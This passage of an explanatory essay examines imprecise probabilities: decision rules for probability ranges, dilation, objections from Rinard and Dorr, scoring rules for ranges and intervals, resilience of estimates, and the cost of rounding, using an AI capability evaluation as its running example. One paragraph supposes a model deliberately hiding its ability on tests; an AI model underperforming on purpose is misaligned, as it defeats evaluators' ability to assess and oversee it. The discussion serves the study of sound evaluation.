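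If safeguards cost 3, the break-even probability rises to 15%. The worst-case rule still favours safeguards, because the worst-case loss is 3 with them and 4 without them. The regret rule now favours omitting them, because the maximum regret is 1 for omitting them and 2.6 for using them. A developer using a single probability of 8% would also omit them, since the expected loss without them, 20 × 0.08 = 1.6, is less than 3. Levi's rule again allows either choice.

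Letting the cost vary shows what each rule amounts to here.

| Basis for the choice | Add safeguards if they cost less than | Equivalent to acting on |
|---|---|---|
| Single number 8% | 1.6 | 8% |
| Smallest maximum regret | 2.2 | 11% |
| Best worst case | 4 | 20% |
| E-admissibility | 0.4 (either action allowed from 0.4 to 4) | any value in the range |

The regret rule's 11% is the midpoint of the range. With two actions and one event, the rule always gives the same answer as the midpoint. Elga's objection to betting on the midpoint therefore applies to the regret rule too, because both restore the exact number the evidence was supposed to exclude.

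Only the worst-case rule leads to the usual choices in the urn example. The lowest probability of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, while it is 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow". The regret rule ranks the bets in each pair equally, and Levi's rule permits every bet. A defender of ranges who relies on the urn therefore has a reason to adopt the worst-case rule, the most cautious of the three, and must accept what it implies for safeguards that cost 3.

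Levi's rule has a different drawback. The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that ranges lead to paralysis because they leave many options incomparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that the theory was meant to represent incomparable options. That is a fair answer about belief, but a developer who would profit from an early release could omit safeguards at any cost above 0.4 and truthfully say it followed the rule. Even if they accepted the same range and the same losses, a regulator using the worst-case rule and a developer using the regret rule would disagree at a cost of 3, so the range alone does not determine the decision.

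### News that widens a range

You toss a fair coin and a coin you know nothing about, without looking at either. Your probability that the fair coin landed heads is 50%, and your range for the unknown coin is 0% to 100%. A friend looks and truthfully tells you that both coins landed the same way up.

Take a member of your credal set that gives heads on the unknown coin a probability of x. It gives two heads a probability of x/2 and two tails (1 − x)/2, so the probability of a match is 1/2 whatever x is. Once you know that the coins match, its probability that the fair coin landed heads is

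(x/2) ÷ (1/2) = x.

Because x can be anything from 0 to 1, your 50% has become a range from 0% to 100%. If your friend had told you that the coins differ, your probability would have been 1 − x, which covers the same range. Statisticians call this widening "dilation".

The philosopher Roger White objects that the news seems to have nothing to do with the fair coin. He also argues that if you know you will end up at 0% to 100% whichever news you get, you should already hold that range, and nobody thinks that about a fair coin. Defenders reply that the news is irrelevant only if x is exactly 1/2. If you knew that the other coin landed heads 90% of the time, a match should raise your probability that the fair coin landed heads to 90%. Each member of the set is updated correctly, but what the news indicates varies from member to member. The two possible results also differ as credal sets, because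 if a match is evidence of heads for a given member, a mismatch is evidence of tails.

Dilation can also happen in testing. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model meets the threshold, and an automated grader then reports that it does. If the grader could be anything from always wrong to always right, the evaluator's range becomes 0% to 100%. If the evaluator knows that the grader is right between 50% and 90% of the time, whether or not the model meets the threshold, the range becomes 50% to 90%. Dilation seems a reasonable response to a source whose reliability can't be assessed, and knowing even roughly how reliable the source is limits how far the range widens.

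Its effect on decisions is harder to defend. Suppose you can pay 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the fair coin landed heads. Before the news, the ticket has an expected gain of 10 cents under every member of your set. After either piece of news, the worst expected result is a loss of 40 cents, so you refuse the ticket under the worst-case rule. By your own standards, you would do better to pay your friend 5 cents not to tell you the news and then buy the ticket.

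Grünwald and Halpern call this time inconsistency, because the best plan made before the news differs from the best choice after it. They explain it by imagining a bookie who picks the least favourable member of the set. The original plan is best if the bookie must pick before the news, while the later choice is best if the bookie picks afterwards. They also prove that the conflict disappears if the set satisfies a condition called rectangularity. Roughly, the set must contain every combination of one member's probabilities for the news with any members' probabilities after each piece of news. For the two coins, this would add a member that gives the fair coin no chance of heads whichever news arrives. The conflict would disappear, but only because the fair coin's range would be 0% to 100% even before the news.

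### A range too wide to learn from

Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, attacks the view that someone with no evidence should have a range of 0% to 100%. In her example, either all the marbles in an urn are green or exactly one tenth of them are, and you have no idea which. You draw a marble and it is green. A member of your set that gave "all green" a probability of q now gives it

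q / (0.1 + 0.9q).

A member that began at 0 stays at 0 and one that began at 1 stays at 1, so your range is still 0% to 100%. It would be the same after four billion green marbles in a row, with each marble returned before the next draw. Leaving out the two endpoints doesn't help, because the other members still cover every value in between.

Rinard also compares a marble from an urn you know is all green with one from an urn you know nothing about. You should clearly be more confident that the first marble will be green. On her interpretation of credal sets, this requires every member of the set to give the first marble a higher probability of being green than the second. A member that gives the second marble a 100% probability can't do that, so the set must exclude some values even when you know nothing about the urn.

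Walley accepted that a maximally wide range stays maximally wide after updating, and regarded it as a trivial model of a trivial state. He pointed out that ranges close to the maximum can still lead to reasonable conclusions. If the range for Rinard's urn starts at 1% to 99%, drawing one green marble raises the lower end to about 9%, and drawing three raises it to 91%. Other researchers would change the updating rule by first discarding any probability distributions in the set that gave the observed evidence a very low probability.

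A range of 2% to 20% avoids the problem. Suppose a test result is ten times as likely if the model meets the threshold as if it doesn't. That result moves the range to about 17% to 71%, and a second, independent result of the same strength moves it to about 67% to 96%. The first result made the range three times as wide even though it taught the evaluator something important, so a reader who took width as a sign of ignorance would misunderstand the update.

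### Where a range should end

One response to Carr's objection to exact endpoints is that several slightly different ranges can all be reasonable on the same evidence. Carr replies that defenders of single numbers can likewise accept several different numbers. Another response is to use a range of 0% to 100% whenever the objective chances are unknown. But they are nearly always unknown, so forecasters would nearly always have to use that range, with the consequences that Rinard's urn example illustrates.

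Grünwald and Halpern reply that exact boundaries are sometimes natural. Ellsberg's urn supports this, since the limits on the probability of drawing blue come from counting marbles. The evaluator's limits of 2% and 20% are less secure. Each comes from a specific account of how well the tests worked, but someone could still ask why the first account gives 2% rather than 3%.

Rinard suggests that "2% to 20%" should mean only that values outside the range are definitely not the evaluator's probability, without implying that every value inside it is a candidate. "1% to 30%" would then also be accurate, but less specific. Walley likewise usually treated a range as an incomplete description of someone's beliefs, and the range can depend on how thoroughly that person was questioned. He conceded that a range meant as a complete description would require distinctions as fine as an exact probability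 does.

These weaker readings make the endpoints easier to defend but harder to use. If safeguards cost 3.9 units, a developer using the worst-case rule adopts them when the range ends at 20%, because the highest expected loss without them is 4, and rejects them when it ends at 19%, because that loss is 3.8. A decision based on a single number is just as sensitive near the break-even probability. But an evaluator who can report either "2% to 20%" or "1% to 30%" with equal accuracy can change the developer's decision by choosing a different range, even if their own view stays the same.

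### What an imprecise belief would be

Carr questions whether a single probability contains any information it shouldn't. You can have a 50% credence that a coin will land heads while doubting that the coin is fair and expecting to revise your credence after three tosses. She argues that the exact number describes your state of mind rather than the coin, and that there is nothing wrong with having a state of mind that someone can describe exactly.

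She also denies that unclear evidence calls for an unclear belief. Suppose you promise someone £100 if they wear neon yellow trousers to a lecture, and they turn up in a borderline shade. It may be indeterminate whether you owe the money, but you have no duty to pay it indeterminately. Similarly, it may be indeterminate which credence the evidence requires, but that doesn't mean it requires an indeterminate credence. Her view doesn't specify which number to adopt, and she thinks it shouldn't, because a rational person with such evidence withholds judgement about which number it requires. An evaluator who accepts her argument may report 8% but can't claim that the evidence favours it over 12%.

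In *Does non-measurability favour imprecision?*, Dorr (2023) admits that he doesn't understand what an imprecise credence is. Some philosophers define it by the prices at which a person would buy and sell bets, and others by beliefs about probabilities or by vagueness in the word "confident". He doubts that they are all describing the same thing. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) note in *Scoring Imprecise Credences* that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise probabilities. An imprecise credence therefore can't be defined as the state that an ideal scoring system would lead people to report.

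Dorr's main example involves two spinners, each with a lamp that lights when the pointer stops on a white point. On the ordinary spinner, white covers one third of the rim. On the strange one, the white points are so irregular that standard mathematics assigns them no total length, and the chance of the lamp lighting has a lower value of 0 and an upper value of 1. A fair coin toss determines which spinner you get. You spin it 30 times and the lamp lights 10 times, the proportion you would expect from the ordinary spinner.

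Dorr thinks you should obviously become more confident that you have the ordinary one. But if you apply the usual updating rule to the range, your upper probability for it rises to 100% while your lower probability falls. After n spins, m of them without a light, the lower probability is

2^m / (2^m + 3^n),

which here is about five in a billion. No results could raise it above its starting value of 50%, because the strange spinner's upper chance of producing any particular sequence is 1.

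The most popular reply is that the strange spinner should have some fixed but unknown chance of lighting on each spin. Dorr answers that the lower probability still wouldn't rise above 50%, since some fixed chance always fits the results at least as well as one third does. A defender could instead deny any link between greater confidence and an increase in the lower probability. Dorr thinks the theory would then lose its connection to the questions about evidence and confidence that made it interesting.

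Suppose an evaluator is considering two hypotheses about an AI model. One is that the model is trying its best and succeeds on a third of the tasks, and the other is that it is hiding its ability in some unspecified way. If the credal set allows any pattern of results to have any probability under the second hypothesis, no test can raise the lower probability that the model is trying its best. To learn from the tests, the evaluator has to assume something about how a model that hides its ability would behave.

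## Rewarding honest reports: scoring numbers and ranges

A person's bets can reveal their probabilities only if they have no reason to bluff. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is 50% likely and must name one price at which an opponent may buy or sell tickets worth $1 each if it happens. If the forecaster expects the opponent to think the event 75% likely, they can name 70 cents and sell tickets they value at 50 cents, without revealing their real probability. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, use a case like this to explain why the statistician Bruno de Finetti turned from bets to scores based on the outcome, which give the forecaster no opponent to outguess.

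### How a score can make honesty pay

The Brier score penalises a report r by its squared distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty is (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone whose real probability is p expects a penalty of

S(r) = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r².

Differentiating with respect to r gives

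S′(r) = −2p(1 − r) + 2(1 − p)r = 2(r − p).

The derivative of the expected penalty with respect to r is negative when r is below p, zero when r equals p, and positive when r is above p. The expected penalty is therefore lowest when the forecaster reports p. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's real belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper, and so are infinitely many other rules.

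Some sensible-looking penalties don't reward honest reports. If the penalty were the distance between the reported probability r and the outcome (1 or 0), an evaluator who believed the true probability was p would expect a penalty of p + (1 − 2p)r. This is lowest at r = 0 whenever p is below 50%, so an evaluator who thought a model 8% likely to meet the threshold would do best to report 0%.

S(r) can also be written as p(1 − p) + (r − p)², so misreporting raises the expected penalty by the square of the difference between the report and the belief. An evaluator who believes the probability is 8% expects a penalty of 0.0736 for reporting 8%, 0.0772 for 2% and 0.0880 for 20%. Reporting 2% instead of 8% adds only 0.0036 to the expected penalty, which would hardly deter an evaluator whose client wants a low number.

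The Brier score also penalizes probabilities that are inconsistent with each other. Suppose an evaluator gives a 60% probability that a model meets the threshold and a 70% probability that it doesn't. The two penalties add up to 0.65 if it does and 0.45 if it doesn't. Lowering both reports by 15 points, to 45% and 55%, cuts the totals to 0.605 and 0.405. The new pair dominates the old one, meaning that it scores better whatever happens. De Finetti proved that forecasts can be dominated in this way exactly when they break the rules of probability.

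### Why the method fails for ranges

If the Brier score were applied to whichever end of a range turned out to be nearer the truth, everyone would report "0% to 100%", which never receives a penalty. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore consider adding the width of the range to the penalty. The penalty for "2% to 20%" is then 0.64 + 0.18 = 0.82 if the model meets the threshold and about 0.18 if it doesn't, compared with 0.81 and 0.01 for a plain "10%". An evaluator whose honest view is "2% to 20%" would therefore receive a lower penalty in either case by reporting 10%.

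Seidenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, no scoring rule for lower and upper probabilities is strictly proper, so no adjustment to the formula solves the problem for every range. Later authors usually cite the 2012 journal version of the proof.

- The score is a single real number that depends only on the reported range and the outcome.
- The score is continuous, so a small change to the range makes only a small change to the score.
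- The forecaster's opinion is a closed and convex credal set over finitely many possibilities. For one event, this means an interval that includes its endpoints and everything in between.
- The forecaster's decision rule agrees with expected utility when the range shrinks to a single number. In a choice between two reports, it always permits one that scores at least as well as the other whatever happens, and it rejects one that scores worse whatever happens.

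The reason is that a range has two ends that can move independently, while the outcome of one event is only yes or no. Suppose we start with "2% to 20%" and gradually raise the lower end to 5%, raise the upper end to 25%, return the lower end to 2%, and return the upper end to 20%. The penalty each range would receive if the event happened changes continuously around this loop and finishes where it began, so at least two different ranges on the loop must have the same penalty.

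If those two ranges also receive equal penalties when the event doesn't happen, the score can't distinguish them. If one receives a lower penalty, it scores at least as well as the other in both cases, and a forecaster who holds the other has no reason to report it. Either way, the rule isn't strictly proper. Single numbers avoid this problem because they lie on a line, and moving up that line lowers the penalty if the event happens and raises it if the event doesn't.

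The argument works for a loop of any size. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler show that only a score that is discontinuous almost everywhere could avoid its conclusion, and that allowing infinite penalties doesn't change this.

Seidenfeld and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring the two ends of the range separately instead of giving the range a single score. For the lower end x, the penalty is (1 − x)² if the event happens and 1 + x² if it doesn't. The extra 1 makes the penalty larger when the event doesn't happen, for any x above 0. A forecaster who judges each report by its worst expected penalty will therefore calculate that penalty using their lowest probability for the event. As with the Brier score, reporting that probability minimizes the expected penalty. A mirror-image score makes their highest probability the best report for the upper end.

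Adding the two scores brings the difficulty back. A forecaster whose honest range is 0% to 100% would receive a total penalty of 2 for reporting that range and 1.5 for reporting "50%". Seidenfeld and colleagues instead rank reports by one of the scores and use the other only to break ties. An organisation couldn't turn this ranking into a payment, because the theorem would again apply to any continuous formula that combined the two scores into one amount.

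The theorem rules out a general system of rewards for ranges, but it doesn't show that holding or reporting a range is always a mistake. An evaluator may report "2% to 20%" honestly out of professional duty, but readers can't assume that scoring encouraged the choice of those endpoints.

A strictly proper score also does not guarantee that a single number is well founded. It rewards evaluators for revealing a number they already have, but evaluators who have none must still submit one. Suppose an evaluator whose range is 2% to 20% follows the worst-case rule and has to give one number for a Brier score. For any report below 50%, the expected penalty is highest if the probability is 20%, and reporting 20% minimizes that penalty, so the evaluator would report 20%. A reader could not distinguish this report from that of someone with a settled probability of 20%.

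### Accuracy as an argument against imprecise belief

Some philosophers have used results like this to argue about which beliefs are rational. In "accuracy-first" epistemology, a belief is rational because of how close to the truth it can be expected to be, and scoring rules measure that closeness. Miriam Schoenfield (2015) argued that accuracy can never require a person to hold a range rather than a single number.

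Berger and Das set out Schoenfield's reasoning in *Accuracy and Credal Imprecision*. As a single-number belief rises from 0% to 100%, its accuracy if the event happens rises continuously from the minimum to the maximum, so for any given range, some number is equally accurate in that case. If that number and the range differed in accuracy when the event didn't happen, one would be at least as accurate as the other in every case and more accurate in one. Schoenfield assumes that a legitimate measure of accuracy never ranks a belief that obeys the rules of probability below another in this way. The number and the range must therefore be equally accurate whether or not the event happens.

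Defenders of ranges could still argue that accuracy permits a range, or that it requires one for questions with more than two possible answers. Berger and Das argue against both claims. They prove, under constraints on accuracy that they consider hard to reject, that every imprecise belief has an equally accurate precise one, and that many of the imprecise beliefs defenders would recommend are certain to be less accurate than some precise belief.

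Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler trace the conflict to the assumption that a rational person must regard their own belief as the only rational one on grounds of accuracy, which they call strict immodesty. They would require only that people regard their own belief as one of the rational ones. Ranges can then be scored, but under some further plausible conditions each range must receive the same score as some single number inside it. For example, scoring every range by its midpoint gives "0% to 100%" the same score as "50%", so a forecaster would have no incentive to report one rather than the other.

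They think a range reflects the quality of the evidence, which is separate from accuracy, so they don't conclude that ranges are irrational. One of their examples compares a historian who knows that the US president Chester Arthur wore mutton chops with a man who believes it because he thinks every nineteenth-century president did. The two beliefs are equally accurate, but the historian has much better evidence. This seems a good answer for a defender of ranges, but it means that a forecaster can't claim "2% to 20%" is closer to the truth than every single number, and the range's value to a reader has to come from what it shows about the evidence.

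Konek (2019), in *IP Scoring Rules*, rejects the requirement that a score leave every range undominated. He thinks ranges serve two competing aims, because a wider range is more likely to include a probability close to the truth but excludes fewer of those far from it. His score is a weighted average of the Brier penalties at the range's two ends, with one weight for the end nearer the truth and the rest for the other. People who care more about avoiding error should put more weight on the nearer end.

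Different weights leave different ranges undominated. With a weight of 0.7 on the nearer end, "30% to 70%" is undominated, but "2% to 20%" is dominated by "4% to 19%", which has a slightly lower penalty whether the event happens (0.7358 against 0.7361) or not (0.0120 against 0.0123). A weight of 7/9 would make "2% to 20%" undominated, but "2% to 10%", which is undominated at 0.7, would become dominated.

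To collect honest reports, Konek proposes tailoring the score to each forecaster. He points out that single-number scores need tailoring too, as Savage knew. His example is a person who has £3, values money on a logarithmic scale, and gives three possibilities 10%, 20% and 70%. If they pay their Brier penalty in pounds, they do best to report 13.6%, 24.3% and 62.1%. The comparison is fair, but the problem is larger for ranges. Small stakes would nearly remove the distortion in the £3 example, because a few pence matter about equally however the forecast turns out. Choosing the right weight for a range requires knowing how far apart its ends are, which is much of what the score was supposed to reveal. *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (Konek, 2023) develops a broader family of scores that penalise a forecaster for accepting losing bets and for not accepting winning ones. It aims to show that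 every consistent set of opinions is undominated under at least one such score, and reports partial progress.

### Scoring a range by the decision it leads to

Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, argue that nobody can evaluate a range without knowing what it is for. In their example, a person uses a rain forecast and the worst-case rule to decide whether to take an umbrella. The forecast's score is the actual loss from that decision.

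In the earlier case where safeguards cost 3 units, a developer using the worst-case rule adds them after a report of "2% to 20%", so the report scores a loss of 3 whatever happens. After a report of "8%", the developer omits them, and the loss is either 0 or 20. One outcome can't show which report was better, so Fröhlich and Williamson also require a data model, an assumption about where the cases come from. Their model allows each case to have a different probability from a given set, like a series of tosses with coins of varying bias. They judge a forecast by its worst average loss across that set. If the set runs from 2% to 20%, the worst average loss is 3 for "2% to 20%" and 4 for "8%".

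The range scores best here, but "20%" would also score 3. For one known decision, a single number can do as well as a range. Fröhlich and Williamson suggest that ranges may become necessary when the forecaster doesn't know what the users stand to lose. For example, a company might want to use the same model to find flaws in its own systems, and lose money only if the model lacks the ability. The company's worst case is 2%, while the developer's is 20%. The range "2% to 20%" would lead both to their worst-case choices in every such decision, but no single number would.

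The score depends on the chosen decision rule and data model, so a forecaster who scores well for one user may score badly for another. Fröhlich and Williamson also find that the best-scoring forecast need not be calibrated, although the two goals coincide for single probabilities. The report "20%", for example, leads the developer to the choice with the best worst-case loss, even though far fewer than 20 in every 100 models may meet the threshold.

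### Drawing the decision rule by lot

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, attribute the difficulty to the forecaster's indecision. A forecaster with a range may find that one report has the better expected score if the probability is 2% and another if it is 20%. If they prefer a report only when it does at least as well at every probability in the range, then even a merely proper rule has to give all reports the same score. Singh and colleagues propose that the decision-maker help the forecaster resolve this indecision. With the evaluator as decision-maker, their scheme has five steps.

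1. The decision-maker announces that they will turn the reported range into one number by putting a weight w on its upper end and 1 − w on its lower end. They will draw w at random between 0 and 1.
2. The evaluator reports a range.
3. The decision-maker draws w. If the report was "2% to 20%", a weight of one third gives 8% and a weight of one half gives 11%.
4. The decision-maker takes the action that is best at that number.
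5. Once the outcome is known, the evaluator receives a fixed fee plus a share of what the decision-maker gained.

The draw has to come after the report. If the decision-maker announced in advance that w would be one half, then "2% to 20%", "5% to 17%" and "11%" would all lead to the same action and earn the same payment. When w is unknown, the evaluator needs a report that gives the right number at every weight. Singh and colleagues assume that for each possible w, the evaluator would resolve their own range with the same weight. An evaluator whose range is 2% to 20% then wants the decision-maker to act on a probability of (2 + 18w)%. Only the honest report achieves this for every w, because the decision-maker acts on the lower end of the reported range when w is 0 and on the upper end when w is 1.

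The scheme needs every weight to be possible and each probability to have its own best action. A developer who can only add or omit safeguards doesn't meet the second condition. With a break-even probability of 5%, "2% to 20%" and "3% to 15%" both lead to safeguards exactly when the weight w is above one sixth, so the two reports would always earn the same payment. A developer who could choose among many levels of protection would come closer to meeting the condition.

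The assumption about how evaluators resolve their own ranges is more demanding. Suppose the payment follows the Brier score of the number that the draw produces. Averaged over possible draws, the penalty for "2% to 20%" is 0.0027 higher than the penalty for "11%", whether or not the model meets the threshold, because the drawn number varies around 11% with a variance of 0.0027. An evaluator who thinks the draw has nothing to do with the model would therefore report 11%. Singh and colleagues describe a forecaster who reports the range because he or she reassesses the event with each possible weight, as if a high draw made it more likely. The scheme avoids the theorem by specifying how forecasters settle their own indecision, and it gives no incentive for honesty to those who settle it differently.

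### A range that can never fail

An organisation could check a forecaster's whole record instead of scoring each report. Höltgen's test does this by comparing the number of events that occurred with the sums of the forecaster's lower and upper probabilities, but a forecaster who always reports "0% to 100%" is certain to pass.

A hundred such reports would be perfectly calibrated in this sense but give a developer no information. If each unsafeguarded model that met the threshold caused a loss of 20 units, the forecasts would imply a total loss between 0 and 2,000 units, which anyone could have said without testing the models. If 8 of the 100 models met the threshold, "2% to 20%" would also pass, but the test would not rank it above the wider range. Readers should therefore consider the width of the ranges when interpreting any pass.

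Höltgen also suggests starting with single probabilities and adding the same margin to each, which may shrink as the number of forecasts grows. A hundred reports of 8% with a margin of 3 percentage points would pass if between 5 and 11 models met the threshold. If the organisation sets the margin in advance, forecasters can't protect themselves by widening their ranges, but the ranges then reflect the organisation's tolerance for error rather than the evaluator's evidence.

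### Prediction intervals have a working score

Forecasts of quantities are easier to score. Suppose an evaluator forecasts the length of the longest task a new model will complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, and gives a 90% prediction interval from 2 to 10 hours. For an interval from l to u, the interval score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which the outcome misses the interval),

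where α is the probability that the forecaster leaves outside the interval. Here α is 0.1, so each hour outside costs 20 points. If the outcome is 12 hours, the score is 8 + (20 × 2) = 48. As with the Brier score, lower is better.

| 90% interval | Score if the outcome is 7 hours | Score if the outcome is 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 8 hours | 2 | 82 |
| 2 to 10 hours | 8 | 48 |
| 1 to 13 hours | 12 | 12 |
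| 0 to 100 hours | 100 | 100 |

An interval wide enough to include almost anything now scores poorly. Raising the upper end by a small amount d always adds d to the score, but subtracts 20d if the outcome lies beyond it. This improves the expected score as long as the probability of a higher outcome is more than 1 in 20. The evaluator therefore does best to leave a 5% chance above the interval and, by the same reasoning, a 5% chance below it.

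Konek describes how the Delphi group, which ran the COVID-19 Forecast Hub for the US Centers for Disease Control, used this method. Modelling teams submitted intervals for cases, hospital admissions and deaths, and the group averaged interval scores at several values of α. By November 2021 it was building a combined forecast from the ten models with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks, giving more weight to those with better records. Konek treats these intervals as imprecise forecasts, but even a forecaster with fully precise beliefs would submit an interval, because the score rewards endpoints that are quantiles of a single probability distribution.

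The interval score can't reward honest probability ranges for a yes-or-no event. If the evaluator counts "meets the threshold" as 1 and "doesn't" as 0, the 90% interval "0 to 1" always scores 1, while "0 to 0" scores 20 if the model meets the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. An evaluator whose probability is p compares a score of 1 with an expected score of 20p and chooses the wider interval when p is above 5%, just as the developer in the running example chooses safeguards. They would give the same interval at 8% as at 60%. To tell these apart, the developer would have to ask for the probability itself and score it with a rule such as Brier's.

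## Saying how firm a number is

An evaluator can report a probability of 8% today together with the interval, such as 2% to 20%, in which she expects her estimate to fall after another month of testing. A developer can use the 8% for today's decision, and the interval shows how firm that number is. Supporters of single numbers can accept this report because it gives one probability for the event, and it also gives readers much of what they want from a range.

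### Lewis's proposal

Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, recommends this kind of report over the common habit of rounding or using vague words. Someone who guesses that the UN has a 12% chance of declaring a famine in South Sudan this year may say "10%" or "pretty unlikely", because "12%" seems to imply accuracy to the nearest point. Lewis objects that the vaguer statement discards part of the guess and still doesn't show how unsure the speaker is. A listener can't tell whether "10%" is exact or approximate, and people interpret words like "unlikely" very differently.

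He compares two probabilities of 50%. The first is that a coin will land heads, and no amount of research will change it much. The second is that it is before noon in a place you have never heard of, and a few seconds of searching online will change it to nearly 0% or 100%.

Lewis suggests two ways to show how firm a number is. One is to give a standard error or an interval, such as 37% with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. He thinks this works best when people will eventually learn the true value, as with a person's height. The other is to say how far the number would probably move if a better estimator produced it. The better estimator could be you after more work ("12%, but another five hours would probably move it by 6 points") or somebody else ("12%, but a group of excellent forecasters might say anything from 0% to 45%"). He prefers this format when nobody will observe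 a true value, so it suits the evaluator, who may find out whether the model meets the threshold but never whether 8% was the right probability.

### How far one more ball moves the number

In the earlier example of an urn of red and blue balls, one observer has seen 6 red and 4 blue draws, and another has seen 60 red and 40 blue. Each ball goes back after the draw. A Beta distribution with parameters a and b conveniently describes beliefs about the share of red balls. Its density at a share x is proportional to x^(a−1)(1 − x)^(b−1), and its mean, a/(a + b), is the probability of red on the next draw. Each red draw adds 1 to a, and each blue draw adds 1 to b.

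If Beta(6,4) describes the first observer and Beta(60,40) the second, both give exactly 60%. (This sets a and b to zero before the first draw. Treating all mixtures as equally likely sets both to 1, which gives the 58.3% and 59.8% mentioned earlier.) If the next ball is red, the first observer's probability rises to 7/11, or 63.6%, and the second's to 61/101, or 60.4%. If it is blue, the probabilities fall to 54.5% and 59.4%.

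More draws would move both observers' estimates further. The table gives the standard deviation, in percentage points, of each observer's later estimate.

| Further draws | Starting from Beta(6,4) | Starting from Beta(60,40) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 14.1 | 3.4 |
| No limit | 14.8 | 4.9 |

The first observer could truthfully say their estimate would likely shift by 4.5 points or by 14, depending on how much more evidence they had in mind. Anyone describing an estimate's resilience therefore has to say how much extra work they mean. A developer who reads "8%, but it could move by 5 points" learns little without knowing whether the evaluator means after another afternoon of testing or another year.

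### Why today's number equals the expected later number

An evaluator can expect to change their mind, but not to change it upwards on average. By the rules of probability,

probability now = sum over possible results of (chance of the result × probability after it).

For the first observer, this average is (0.6 × 63.6%) + (0.4 × 54.5%) = 60%. An evaluator who forecasts 8% today but expects the tests to raise that to 12% on average already has reason to say 12%.

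This restricts what a forecaster can consistently say about an estimate's resilience. Lewis gives the example of a 37% estimate that might go up or down by a factor of 2 after an hour's thought. If those are the only possibilities, the estimate must have a one-in-three chance of doubling to 74% and a two-in-three chance of halving to 18.5%, because with any other chances the expected estimate would not be 37%.

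The evaluator can follow the rule and still predict the more likely direction. In the running example, further testing would lower the 8% to 2% with a probability of two thirds and raise it to 20% with a probability of one third. The evaluator will probably revise downwards, but an upward revision would be twice as large. The standard deviation of the later number is about 8.5 points, but "8%, with a standard error of 8.5 points" would suggest a symmetrical range that extends below zero. For small probabilities, evaluators do better to state the possible later values and the probability of each.

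A forecaster describing how resilient a probability is should leave out foreseeable changes of mind that wouldn't be based on evidence about the event. *Disentangling some important forecasting concepts terms*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a forecaster with a 1% chance of a brain injury that would lead them to put an event at 90% instead of 10%. An evaluator should likewise leave out any expected pressure from a client to lower the number.

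### A range as a forecast of later views

If Bob's range of 30% to 43% for the election is a forecast of his own later probability, he needs to say on what date he will hold that probability, because every forecaster will have moved to 0% or 100% by the time the result is known, however much evidence they started with. He also needs to state the chance that the range will contain his later probability. The range is then a prediction interval, and the interval score can reward him for reporting it honestly.

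Lewis counts the ability to check such statements as a minor benefit of his proposal. But a forecaster controls both the interval and the later number. An evaluator who has predicted a figure between 5% and 12% may be reluctant to report 25%, even if new results support it. A developer could reduce this problem by asking a second team to produce the later number.

The commenter on *Ranges of Probabilities* took a range to mean having no reason to favour one value within it. Resilience can't express this, because how easily a number would move is separate from how well founded it is. Your 50% for whether the number of people born in 1984 was even would change completely if you looked up the figure, but it is the obvious answer today. If the stranger with the toothpaste and the jellyfish leaves without showing you anything else, your probability for the next object may never change again, yet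 you still have no grounds for choosing 54% over 18%. An evaluator who has run every available test may be in the same position, in which case adding "I don't expect this to move" to "8%" would make the number sound better founded than it is.

An evaluator who ignores new results will correctly predict that their number won't move, so a stubborn forecast can also look resilient. Lewis's comparison with other forecasters helps here, because a stubborn evaluator may still admit that an independent group could say 30%. A developer can't tell from the size of the likely shift which test would be worth waiting for, or whether the same doubt applies to a second model.

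### What rounding costs

A large forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency offers evidence for Lewis's claim that rounding discards information. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) analysed 888,328 forecasts made between 2011 and 2015 by 1,832 members of the Good Judgment Project, which competed in the tournament. They gave percentages on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

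Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0% to 100% into bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and measured how much this worsened the Brier score on each question. Two bins correspond to phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that something is more likely than not. Three correspond to low, moderate and high confidence. Seven correspond to official lists of likelihood terms, with bins of either equal width or the unequal widths in a 2015 US intelligence standard. The table shows the average increase in the Brier score. "Superforecasters" are the top 2% of each year's participants.

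| Forecasters | 7 unequal bins | 7 equal bins | 3 bins | 2 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Rounding forecasts into two or three bins clearly loses a lot of accuracy. With seven bins, most people lose little and the best forecasters lose much more. Superforecasters' penalty scores rose by a median of 10.2% with seven equal bins. Their percentage increases look large partly because their original scores were close to zero. For example, a 1% forecast for an event that doesn't happen has a penalty of 0.0001, and moving it to 7.1%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven equal bins, raises the penalty about fiftyfold to 0.005.

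Rounding to the nearest 10% is more common than using seven bins, and finer. Lewis reports that it significantly worsened superforecasters' scores but not other participants', and that rounding to the nearest 5% did no significant harm even to superforecasters' scores. Econlib (2015), however, quotes *Superforecasting* as saying that superforecasters lost accuracy even at the nearest 5%, while regular forecasters lost little at the nearest 20%. The two accounts conflict over 5%, but both imply that rounding to the nearest 10% made the best forecasters less accurate.

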